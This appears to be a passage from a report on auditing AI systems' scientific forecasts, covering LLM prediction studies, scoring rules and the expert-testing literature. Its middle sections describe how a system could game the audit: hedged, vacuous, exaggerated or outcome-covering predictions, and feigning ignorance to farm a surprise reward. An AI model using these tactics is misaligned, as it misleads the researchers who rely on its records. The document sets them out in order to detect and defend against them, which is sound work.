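Language models have done well at predicting how people respond in surveys. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 preregistered experiments that measured 469 effects in representative samples of Americans. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate participants' answers under each condition, then predicted each effect from the difference between the simulated groups.

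These predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are a harder standard than the individual experts in *SciPredict* because pooling cancels some individual errors. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to that of pooled experts.

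GPT-4 is several generations old, and training on past experiments can improve such predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues found that training models on individual answers from 210 studies made them better at predicting responses in new studies.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also found that GPT-4 overestimated the effect sizes. This seems to contradict the underestimation that Bansal and colleagues report, but the difference may be partly due to whether one starts from the predictions or from the results.

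The outcome in a prediction record depends on the size of the effect, so a system can predict the wrong outcome even when its predictions correlate highly with the results. For example, a system that doubled the size of every effect would still rank the effects correctly, but it would predict a 12% fall in the catalyst's rate, recorded as "falls", when the true fall was 6%, recorded as "unchanged".

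### Probabilities for biological hypotheses

Igoe and colleagues asked models for probabilities that a proper scoring rule could score, which none of the studies above did. They used 96,000 hypotheses in three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to which human traits. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and states the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis.

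Igoe and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well models rank hypotheses. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.737, but neither model's Brier score was significantly better than that of a forecaster who always answered 50%.

A model can rank hypotheses better than chance and still have a poor Brier score. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to hypotheses that are true 70% of the time, and 10% to an equal number that are true 30% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.70, but its Brier score is 0.275 on the scale that Igoe and colleagues use, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Multiplying the model's odds by 3.7 would change its answers to about 71% and 29% and improve its Brier score to 0.21.

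The real models also gave the hypotheses probabilities that were too low, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. The test's design may explain some of this, because Igoe and colleagues selected equal numbers of true and false hypotheses from data in which the two are unevenly mixed. If a model started from the assumption that most drugs don't affect most genes, its probabilities would be too low for this test, even if they suited ordinary research. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so the uneven mix is probably not the whole explanation.

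The models also overreacted to individual results. To measure this, Igoe and colleagues compared the weight of evidence a model gave a result with how much more often hypotheses with such results turned out to be true. The open model Qwen3, run without reasoning, did worst, with updates about eight times too large. A result it treated as worth 8 decibans (about 6 to 1) was worth about 1 deciban (1.3 to 1). Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less, but still clearly.

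Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on the task. In *SciPredict*, a language model that classified the errors labelled about 44% of the wrong answers as falsely certain. Bansal and colleagues cite work reporting that models' forecasts of world events stay too close to 50%. Rather than apply a standard correction, an auditor should therefore fit one to the system's earlier forecasts in the same field, once there are enough outcomes, and apply it only to new forecasts. The auditor should also report the uncorrected score, because the correction is not part of the system's own skill.

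### Training for calibration and choosing experiments

Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, under proper scoring rules. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.820, better than both frontier models. A different version came closest to updating by the right amount, so a good average score does not guarantee that a model weighs each result correctly.

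A version trained on two of the three areas and tested on the third still gave well-calibrated probabilities, but it was much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true.

Calibrated probabilities can help with choosing experiments. In another test, the system could choose from 16 experiments and reveal one result at a time. When asked directly which to run first, the frontier models and Ibis0 chose experiments that yielded at most 0.062 bits of information on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. When a program instead used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate each experiment's expected information gain, the first choice yielded 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times as much as the best direct answer. Training alone made no difference to the choice, and the improvement came from doing the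 calculation with trained models.

The factor of 2.5 probably overstates the method's advantage, because the program chose experiments that should reduce an Ibis0 model's uncertainty, and Igoe and colleagues scored every choice by how much it reduced such a model's uncertainty. When they instead tracked how quickly belief in the correct answer grew, the method needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5. Igoe and colleagues work at Edison Scientific, which builds AI research systems and so has a commercial interest in the result, though they have released the data, code and models for others to check.

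### Predicting what would happen if a hypothesis were true

All these studies measure how accurately AI systems forecast what will happen. A prediction record also has to state what would happen if each rival hypothesis were true, including the false ones, and a system can be good at one task and bad at the other.

*SciPredict* includes a question on what X-ray measurements would reveal about the role of palladium oxide in palladium catalysts that release hydrogen from a formate solution. The answer was that the oxide quickly turns into metal and then into a hydride, so it plays no direct part in making the hydrogen. A system might get this right because it has read that palladium oxide tends to turn into metal under such conditions. A prediction record would also have to include what the X-rays would show if the oxide were the active catalyst. In that case the oxide should persist while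 hydrogen forms, but a system could answer the original question without working that out.

The reverse can happen in the catalyst experiment. Suppose a system states the right probabilities under both product inhibition and catalyst death, but is 95% sure that the catalyst is dying. If the product is actually blocking the catalyst, the system's overall forecast gives a fall in the rate a probability of only 0.135. Its log score would average about 2.5 bits, much worse than the 1.58 bits from assigning equal probabilities to the outcomes. An auditor who looked only at this score would wrongly conclude that the system did not understand the chemistry.

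Igoe and colleagues built a simulator that predicts experimental results for Ibis0. Ideally, it would have predicted each result twice, first assuming that the main hypothesis was true and then assuming that it was false. They considered this difficult because it requires reasoning about how one experiment bears on the result of another, such as what a drug that reduces a gene's activity in lung cancer cells should do in breast cancer cells. They instead told the simulator whether the experiment would support the narrower hypothesis that it tests directly, such as that the drug reduces the gene's activity in breast cancer cells. That makes the result much easier to predict, because the simulator has already been given most of the answer.

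The overreaction that Igoe and colleagues measured might also affect prediction records. If a system's likelihood ratios were twice as strong in decibans as they should be, its ratio of 8 to 1 for a fall in the catalyst's rate should be only about 2.8 to 1. But they measured how far models changed their beliefs after seeing a result, and a model might state likelihoods more carefully or less carefully before seeing it.

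Researchers could establish a baseline by having AI systems and specialists predict the results of the same simulated experiments. In the kinetics benchmark, twenty mechanisms under ten sets of conditions would give 200 predictions to score for each forecaster.

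## How hedged, vacuous and exaggerated predictions game the audit

A system that knows how the auditor scores a record can write predictions to suit the score, even without a plan to deceive. If a developer trains a system to improve its score, or keeps whichever version scores best, the system will make more of the predictions that raise the score, including useless ones.

### Hedging

A hedged prediction spreads its probability over so many outcomes that few results would count against it. In the catalyst record, the system could replace its prediction for product inhibition with 0.45 for a fall, 0.40 for no change and 0.15 for a rise, and its prediction for catalyst death with 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15. No result would favour either hypothesis by more than about 1.3 to 1. If inhibition is true and the original probabilities were right, it would take about 27 runs, instead of about four, for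 the evidence to favour inhibition by 100 to 1. A system with a favourite hypothesis could use hedged predictions to put off rejecting it for a long time.

Hedging barely changes the forecast score. If the rate falls, the log score worsens only from 1.15 to 1.32 bits, and if the rate rises, the hedged record scores better than the original. On average, hedging worsens the score by about 0.04 bits a run. Even an auditor with both versions of the record would need about 240 runs before the average difference reached two standard errors.

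The system can avoid even that small penalty by recording its overall forecast (0.45, 0.475 and 0.075) as the prediction of each hypothesis. Its overall forecast and score stay the same, but no result can then favour either hypothesis.

Expected information gain drops from 0.41 bits to 0.009 for the hedged record and to 0 for the copied forecast, so an auditor can catch both before anyone uses laboratory time. The auditor can then send the record back and ask why its predictions are so similar.

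A system can also hedge after the result, by refusing to draw a conclusion from it. *Claim Validation* (2014) analyses this problem for general claims such as "all swans are white". An expert who is allowed to keep doubting such a claim, however much evidence supports it, can evade rejection, but testers can reject one who must accept that well-supported claims are probably true. The audit has a similar safeguard, because the auditor computes the new probabilities from the locked record and the system cannot decide how much a result counts.

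### Vacuous predictions

A prediction is vacuous if no result could contradict it, or if every rival hypothesis makes it equally. The crudest kind relies on vague wording, such as "added product will modulate the catalyst's behaviour", which no instrument reading could contradict. The record prevents this by listing outcomes, each with a cutoff and a probability.

A prediction can also be measurable but almost certain to come true. For example, the system might record that some starting material will remain after the first second, with a probability of 0.99 under both hypotheses. If correct, that prediction would score 0.01 bits, which is almost perfect. If the record covered five quantities and four were of this kind, the average log score would improve from 1.31 to about 0.27 bits per quantity, although the system had shown no extra knowledge. The auditor should calculate the expected information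 gain for each quantity separately and exclude from the score any quantity on which the hypotheses agree.

An AI system can also use auxiliary assumptions to protect a hypothesis from a failed prediction. It might record that inhibition implies a fall "unless the product has degraded, the solvent competes for the catalyst, or the catalyst rests in a form that the product cannot reach". The hypothesis then fits any result, because one of these exceptions can explain the absence of a fall.

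The remedy is to require a probability for each exception and check that these probabilities are consistent with the overall prediction. Suppose each of the three exceptions has an independent 10% chance of applying, and that if any applied, the rate would fall only 10% of the time. The chance that at least one applies is then 27%, so the probability of a fall under inhibition can be at most 0.76. A prediction of 0.80 would be inconsistent with those numbers.

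The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that a successful prediction supports a theory to the extent that the result would have been unlikely if the theory were false. Safe predictions therefore prove little. He imagined a theory of climate that predicts rain at some time in April. Rain that month would impress nobody. Correctly predicting the number of rainy days would be a little more impressive, and correctly predicting which days would deserve serious attention.

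The likelihood ratio accounts for how probable a result was under the rival hypothesis. A fall had a probability of 0.80 under inhibition and only 0.10 under catalyst death, so it supports inhibition by 8 to 1. If the probability under catalyst death had been 0.75, the same result would have supported inhibition by only 1.07 to 1.

Meehl also pointed out, in a 1967 paper comparing psychology with physics, that better instruments can make it easier for a weak prediction to pass a test. Two groups of people almost always differ a little on any measure, so a precise enough study will find a difference, and a theory that predicts only its direction has about an even chance of being right. The catalyst record would have the same weakness if its only outcomes were "lower" and "higher", but its band from 90% to 110% prevents this.

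Researchers often supported a psychological theory that had adjustable constants by showing that it fitted their data closely. Roberts and Pashler argued in *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000) that a close fit is weak evidence unless readers also know which plausible results the theory could not have fitted, and whether the data are precise enough to rule those results out.

In the example used earlier, the formula for product inhibition can fit any rate from 9% to 99% of normal, because K, the amount of product that halves the rate, could be anywhere from 0.05 to 50. If the reading is 62%, someone can set K to 0.82 and report a perfect fit. They could have fitted a reading of 40% or 85% just as well by choosing a different K.

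A second dose makes the prediction risky in Meehl's sense. If the first dose reduces the rate to a fraction r of normal, the formula implies that twice as much product will reduce it to r/(2 − r), whatever K is. So if the first reading is 62%, the second should be about 45%. The system can lock this rule before either run, and a second reading of 60% would count heavily against simple binding.

### Covering every outcome

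Suppose the system lists three rival hypotheses and predicts that the rate is certain to fall if the product blocks the catalyst, stay the same if the catalyst is dying, and rise if the product helps to activate the catalyst. One of these predictions has to come true, so every experiment appears to confirm one hypothesis and refute the other two. The expected information gain is 1.58 bits, the most any experiment can yield about three equally probable hypotheses.

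With equal weights, the overall forecast gives each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, so its log score is 1.58 bits whatever happens, no better than that of a forecaster with no information. The auditor should therefore not credit the system with foresight just because one of its predictions succeeded.

An excellent experiment would produce the same numbers, though. If three serious hypotheses implied three different outcomes, an honest system with no idea which was true would also score 1.58 bits. The two cases differ in whether the predictions follow from the hypotheses. Here they don't, because the product might bind too loosely for inhibition to cause a measurable fall. Only an independent derivation or a simulation would reveal that.

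A different follow-up experiment also helps, because a system that understood the surviving hypothesis should now forecast better than chance. A system that was only covering the outcomes would have to split the survivor into three new versions, one for each outcome. If it did this for ten experiments in a row, one version out of 59,049 possible sequences would have predicted all ten results correctly. But the overall forecasts would have a total log score of 15.8 bits, the same as guessing. The trick resembles locking many contradictory records and revealing the best one, except that here the auditor can see all the versions.

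### Exaggeration

If the auditor rewards contrast between the predictions, a system can increase that contrast by overstating them. It might give the three outcomes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 under inhibition, and 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 under catalyst death. The expected information gain would then appear to be 0.91 bits instead of 0.41, although the experiment hasn't changed.

Suppose inhibition is true and its original probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 were right. The rate will stay the same in 15% of runs, and in those runs the exaggerated record will favour the wrong hypothesis by 98 to 1. The log score of the prediction for inhibition will average 1.35 bits a run instead of 0.88, which is 0.47 bits worse.

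An auditor who looks only at the overall forecast will see much less of this. If inhibition is true, its score worsens by only about 0.03 bits on average, because the two exaggerations largely cancel when the system combines the predictions.

Unexpected results are a better warning of exaggeration. The exaggerated record assigns a rise a probability of 0.01 under both hypotheses, while the original record assigns it 0.075 overall. In 40 independent experiments of this kind, the original probabilities imply about three rises. If the exaggerated probabilities were right, the chance of three or more rises would be less than 1%.

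The auditor can also check the conclusions once later work settles which hypothesis was true. If the rate falls or stays the same, the exaggerated record makes one hypothesis 99% probable. If the original probabilities were right and each hypothesis is true half the time, those conclusions will be correct only about 86% of the time.

### Rewarding surprise

Some discovery systems already use a reward with a similar weakness. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explores a dataset without a research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis and tests it by writing and running code. The program asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the result, and uses the answers to estimate how far the model's belief has moved. If the belief crosses 50%, the program counts the result as a surprise and searches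 for more hypotheses nearby.

In tests on 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with advanced degrees in science and engineering agreed that about two thirds of a sample of these were surprising. When the program instead searched for hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was between 11% and 21%. So the measure finds results that surprise people, and does so far better than the model's own ratings.

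Surprise would be a poor way to score a prediction record because it rewards being wrong beforehand. A system that forecast every result correctly would never be surprised. A closely related measure, expected information gain, is the average size of the belief change an observer should expect from an experiment. A system that reports its own beliefs before and after the result can inflate both measures, for example by overreacting to what it sees.

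A model could also game the reward by feigning ignorance. If it answers "true" five times out of ten before seeing the result, its estimated belief is exactly 50%, and the published formula then counts any change in that belief as a surprise. A model that claimed to have no opinion about anything would constantly register surprises. Agarwal and colleagues used the reward to guide the search, not to train the model, so their model had no incentive to feign ignorance, but a model trained on the reward would.

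*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision that deals with a different fault. The original program ignored its earlier discoveries when it measured surprise. If it had already found that one measure of wealth predicts education, it could still count the same finding for a second, similar measure as surprising. Specialists judged that earlier results would have been informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

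The revised program gives the model the 25 most similar earlier results before eliciting its beliefs. In runs of 200 hypotheses, this reduced the average number of surprises from about 85 to 53. The earlier results removed more than half of the original surprises but also created some new ones.

Using the revised measure as the reward barely changed how many of these better-founded surprises the search found. The number rose by about 31% only when Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the program chose hypotheses. The new method skipped duplicates and hypotheses about which earlier results had already substantially changed the model's belief, and it preferred hypotheses least like those already tested.

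The revision also requires a belief to move by at least 30 percentage points, which rules out tiny shifts from 50%. A shift from 50% to 90% still counts, though, and the same model still supplies both numbers. An auditor who wants to measure surprise should instead compare the result with a specialist's forecast.

### Requiring contrast before the run and accuracy after it

One measure can penalise the opposite faults of hedging and exaggeration. It requires experiments in which the auditor knows the true hypothesis, such as simulations or tests on a well-understood catalyst. For each run, the auditor divides the true hypothesis's probability after the result by its probability before, and takes the base-2 logarithm. The average over many runs is the information gain the record delivered, which the auditor can compare with the gain claimed in advance.

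For example, if inhibition is true and a fall raises its probability from 50% to 89%, the record delivers 0.83 bits. If the rate stays the same and the probability drops to 16%, it delivers −1.66 bits. The table assumes that each hypothesis is true half the time and that the original probabilities are right:

| Record | Gain claimed (bits) | Gain delivered (bits) | Log score of the overall forecast (bits) |
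|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.31 |
| Hedged | 0.009 | 0.11 | 1.35 |
| Overall forecast copied under both rivals | 0 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Exaggerated | 0.91 | 0.08 | 1.44 |

Readers who rely on the hedged record gain more information than it implies, while those who rely on the exaggerated record gain much less than it implies. When inhibition is the true hypothesis, the exaggerated record gives its readers −0.06 bits on average, so by this measure the experiment leaves them slightly worse off than if nobody had run it.

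The gain delivered is a log score for the hypotheses rather than the outcomes, so a system gets its best expected score by stating the right likelihood ratios. The gain depends only on those ratios. A system that gave a rise a probability of 0.005 under inhibition and 0.01 under catalyst death, instead of 0.05 and 0.10, would have the same likelihood ratio for a rise but would be far too confident that no rise would occur. The auditor therefore still needs the ordinary forecast score.

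In practice, a combined rule could work like this:

1. Before the run, the expected information gain has to reach a minimum that the auditor chose for that experiment. The auditor calculates it from predictions that a second party has checked, and gives no credit for exceeding the minimum.
2. The auditor simulates each rival where possible and compares the gain delivered with the gain claimed.
3. After the run, the auditor compares the system's log score with the scores of other forecasters on the same experiment.

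The minimum excludes hedged and vacuous records. The system has no reason to exaggerate beyond it, because a higher figure brings no extra reward. The system might still exaggerate enough to reach the minimum and get a weak experiment approved, so the second party has to check the predictions.

### Telling honest uncertainty from evasion

A broad prediction may be the right one. If nobody has measured how tightly the product binds, a careful chemist might also put the probability of a fall under the inhibition hypothesis at only 0.45. Penalising every broad prediction would teach the system to exaggerate.

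The simplest check is to ask other forecasters. If two specialists and a model from another developer also give broad predictions, the uncertainty is probably real, and the chemist should look for a better experiment. If they all put the probability of a fall at about 0.80, the system has to explain what they overlooked.

The auditor can also ask what information would narrow the prediction. If the system attributes a broad prediction to the unknown binding strength, it should be able to make definite predictions for particular values. For the amount of product in the catalyst experiment, the formula gives a rate of about 29% of normal if K is 0.2 and 91% if K is 5. A system that gives the same broad prediction in both cases is either evading the question or unable to work out what inhibition implies.

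Another option is to set a deadline for a sharp prediction. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) describe a test in which an expert names a date by which it will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply. They show that an informed expert passes and an uninformed one cannot manipulate the test, provided the theories belong to a class that people can learn from data. No such test works if any theory is allowed. A catalyst system might be unsure of the first result but promise that, after runs with two different doses, it will predict the third to within five percentage points. If it keeps postponing the date, the auditor has good reason to suspect evasion.

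Over many records, the auditor can measure sharpness, which is how far a forecaster's probabilities depart from the usual frequencies. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half of the days when the second forecaster says 50%. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

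Foster and Hart use the fact that the Brier score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The refinement part measures how well the forecaster has sorted the cases into groups with different outcomes, and this is the part that shows expertise.

Suppose the rate falls in 45 of 100 catalyst experiments. A system that predicts a 45% chance of a fall every time is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.248 on the yes-or-no scale. Another system predicts 80% for half of the experiments and 10% for the other half, and the rate falls that often in each half. It is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score of 0.125.

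A system that hedges to protect a favourite hypothesis also makes vaguer predictions for it than for its rivals. Suppose that across 30 records, the system's predictions have an average entropy of 1.4 bits for the hypotheses it favours and 0.9 bits for the rivals. If a specialist's predictions for the same hypotheses show no such gap, the chemistry is unlikely to explain it. General overconfidence or underconfidence would not explain the gap either, because it would affect both sets of predictions alike.

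### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

These checks compare the system with another forecaster wherever possible. Economists and statisticians have shown why a test of one forecaster alone is much weaker than it looks.

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster always announces a definite number, the opponent can make the forecasts miscalibrated, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. If the forecaster chooses at random between nearby numbers, such as 49% and 51%, the opponent has to choose the weather without knowing which will come up. By adjusting the odds of each number according to past errors, the forecaster can bring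 its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the opponent does.

The result requires a long series of forecasts and a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next one. It applies only to calibration. The forecaster in the proof cannot predict which days will be wet, so it can still have a poor Brier score.

Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond calibration. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* summarises this line of research: if an expert who knows the true probabilities can pass a test by reporting them honestly, an expert who knows nothing can pass it by forecasting strategically.

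The usual proof also treats the test as a game, played between the expert and an opponent who chooses the outcomes. Suppose the test passes an honest, informed expert at least 95% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. If an ignorant expert knew how the opponent would choose the outcomes, it could report those probabilities and pass 95% of the time. Under certain conditions, the minimax theorem from game theory then implies that the expert can do about as well without knowing the opponent's strategy. It can use a single method of choosing forecasts at random that passes about 95% of the time against any sequence of outcomes.

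In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2011) show that requiring predictions that a result could refute isn't enough to prevent this. They imagine that Alice pays Bob a small amount for a theory that declares some results impossible, and imposes a large penalty if one of those results occurs. Bob knows nothing and is so pessimistic that he judges every strategy by the worst data that could arrive. He would refuse the contract if he had to choose one particular theory, because some data would refute it, but he accepts if he can pick his theory at random.

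In the simplest example, Alice will draw a ball from an urn, and the ball may be any of 100 colours. Bob picks one colour at random and declares it impossible. Whatever the urn contains, the chance that Alice draws that colour and proves him wrong is 1 in 100. With a long series of observations, he can make this chance as small as he likes by ruling out only particular long sequences.

A system could do the same with the catalyst by predicting that the next ten runs will not produce one specific sequence of falls, rises and unchanged rates. If it picks the sequence at random from the 59,049 possibilities, the chance of refutation is 1 in 59,049. The prediction is falsifiable, but it carries almost no risk, and every rival hypothesis would make nearly the same one.

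Olszewski and Sandroni also describe a penalty contract that an informed expert would accept and an ignorant one would refuse. With swans, for example, Alice picks a date so late that Bob's theory makes it very unlikely that the first non-white swan will appear after it, and she penalises him if it does. An ignorant Bob cannot protect himself by choosing theories at random, because the first non-white swan might appear later than almost any date those theories allow for. But Alice may have to wait indefinitely, which makes the contract useless for an audit of 20 experiments.

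The impossibility results depend on the strong assumptions that Alice starts with no view about which theories are plausible and must use a test that passes every informed expert, whatever the truth is. An auditor who knows some chemistry can do better. Colin Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester has prior beliefs about the process and accepts a small chance, according to those beliefs, of failing a true expert. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (2023) argues that demanding falsifiable theories helps to identify experts if those experts can gather more information to refine what they know. That assumption suits an AI system that can run simulations before it writes its predictions.

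Conditional predictions also make the audit harder to game. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that an ignorant expert can pass a wide class of tests, and that the tests such an expert cannot pass must use predictions that depend on data nobody has seen yet. The rule for the second dose of product is such a prediction, because it gives the expected second reading for every possible first reading. A record with such rules gives the auditor much more to check than a forecast of the next result alone.

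The log score avoids part of the problem, since a system cannot expect to match an informed forecaster's score by guessing. But a fixed pass mark brings the problem back. If the auditor required an average below 1.2 bits in the catalyst experiment, an honest chemist who had the right probabilities but didn't know which hypothesis was true would probably fail, with an average of 1.31. If the auditor raised the mark to 1.6 bits so that honest forecasters were unlikely to fail, a system that gave all three outcomes equal probability would pass with 1.58.

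### Why comparing forecasters helps

An auditor who can compare two forecasters doesn't have to decide in advance how good a score should be. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. The test needs no prior knowledge of those probabilities and reaches any desired precision within a fixed number of forecasts.

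The test multiplies the probabilities that each expert gave to what happened and ranks the expert with the larger product higher, which is equivalent to ranking by lower total log score. Suppose a chemist knows that the reaction product blocks the catalyst, while a second forecaster gives every outcome equal probability. The chemist's advantage averages 0.70 bits a run, so after ten runs the chemist's product of probabilities is typically about 130 times the second forecaster's. A forecaster without the chemist's knowledge can keep up only by giving nearly the same probabilities as the chemist almost every time.

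One of the two experts has to be informed. If both are ignorant, the test still picks a winner, but winning proves nothing.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a different comparison, called cross-calibration. The tester groups the occasions by what both forecasters said. Suppose one often says 40% when the other says 30%. The event cannot happen both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions, so at least one forecaster must fail if the disagreement continues.

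An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. When such an expert is present, an ignorant forecaster will fail except on a set of possible processes that Feinberg and Stewart call small. They mean "small" in a topological sense, which doesn't translate into a probability, and there may be no fixed limit on how long it takes to expose the ignorant forecaster. Comparing log scores is more practical for an audit with a few dozen experiments.

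A stricter version of cross-calibration can help even when no true expert is available. Two ignorant forecasters cannot both pass it, except in a small set of cases, though it may also fail some true experts. This works only if the forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices. Feinberg and Stewart warn that forecasters who coordinate can act as one and manipulate the test.

### When one system writes every rival's prediction

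A prediction record already seems to contain several forecasters, one for each hypothesis. Whether the theorems apply to them depends on what the auditor wants to learn.

Much of this help remains if the question is which hypothesis is true, because the likelihood ratio compares the rivals' predictions as Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare experts. If inhibition is true and the system has correctly stated the probabilities it implies, then over enough independent runs the evidence will not favour catalyst death, whatever the system wrote for it. At worst, the system can give catalyst death the same prediction as inhibition, so that the evidence never separates the two. But if the true hypothesis is missing, or the system has misstated what it predicts, the list has no equivalent of an informed expert and the guarantee no longer holds.

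Comparing rival predictions does not help show whether the system knows anything, because one author can coordinate them all, a possibility Feinberg and Stewart had to exclude. In covering, for example, the system arranges the rivals' predictions so that one always succeeds. That success is no evidence of knowledge, because the system would have had a success to report whatever happened.

Asking a separate copy of the same model to write each prediction is only a partial remedy, because the copies have the same gaps in knowledge. If two copies forecast the result and always agree, there are no disagreements for cross-calibration to use, so it becomes an ordinary calibration test, which an ignorant forecaster can pass.

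The auditor therefore needs at least one forecaster that the system does not control. A specialist who knows the reaction is best, and a simulator with measured constants can do the same job. A model from another developer is a cheaper but weaker substitute. Each should forecast the result before the run without seeing the system's record, and the auditor should compare the log scores across all the experiments.

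A simple baseline, such as equal probabilities or the usual frequency of each outcome, is also worth including because it takes almost no effort to produce. A system that cannot beat it has shown no ability to forecast those experiments. The baseline cannot replace an informed forecaster, though, because a system may beat it and still know much less than a specialist. In a new field with no such forecaster, the auditor can report which system forecast better but has no grounds for calling that system an expert.
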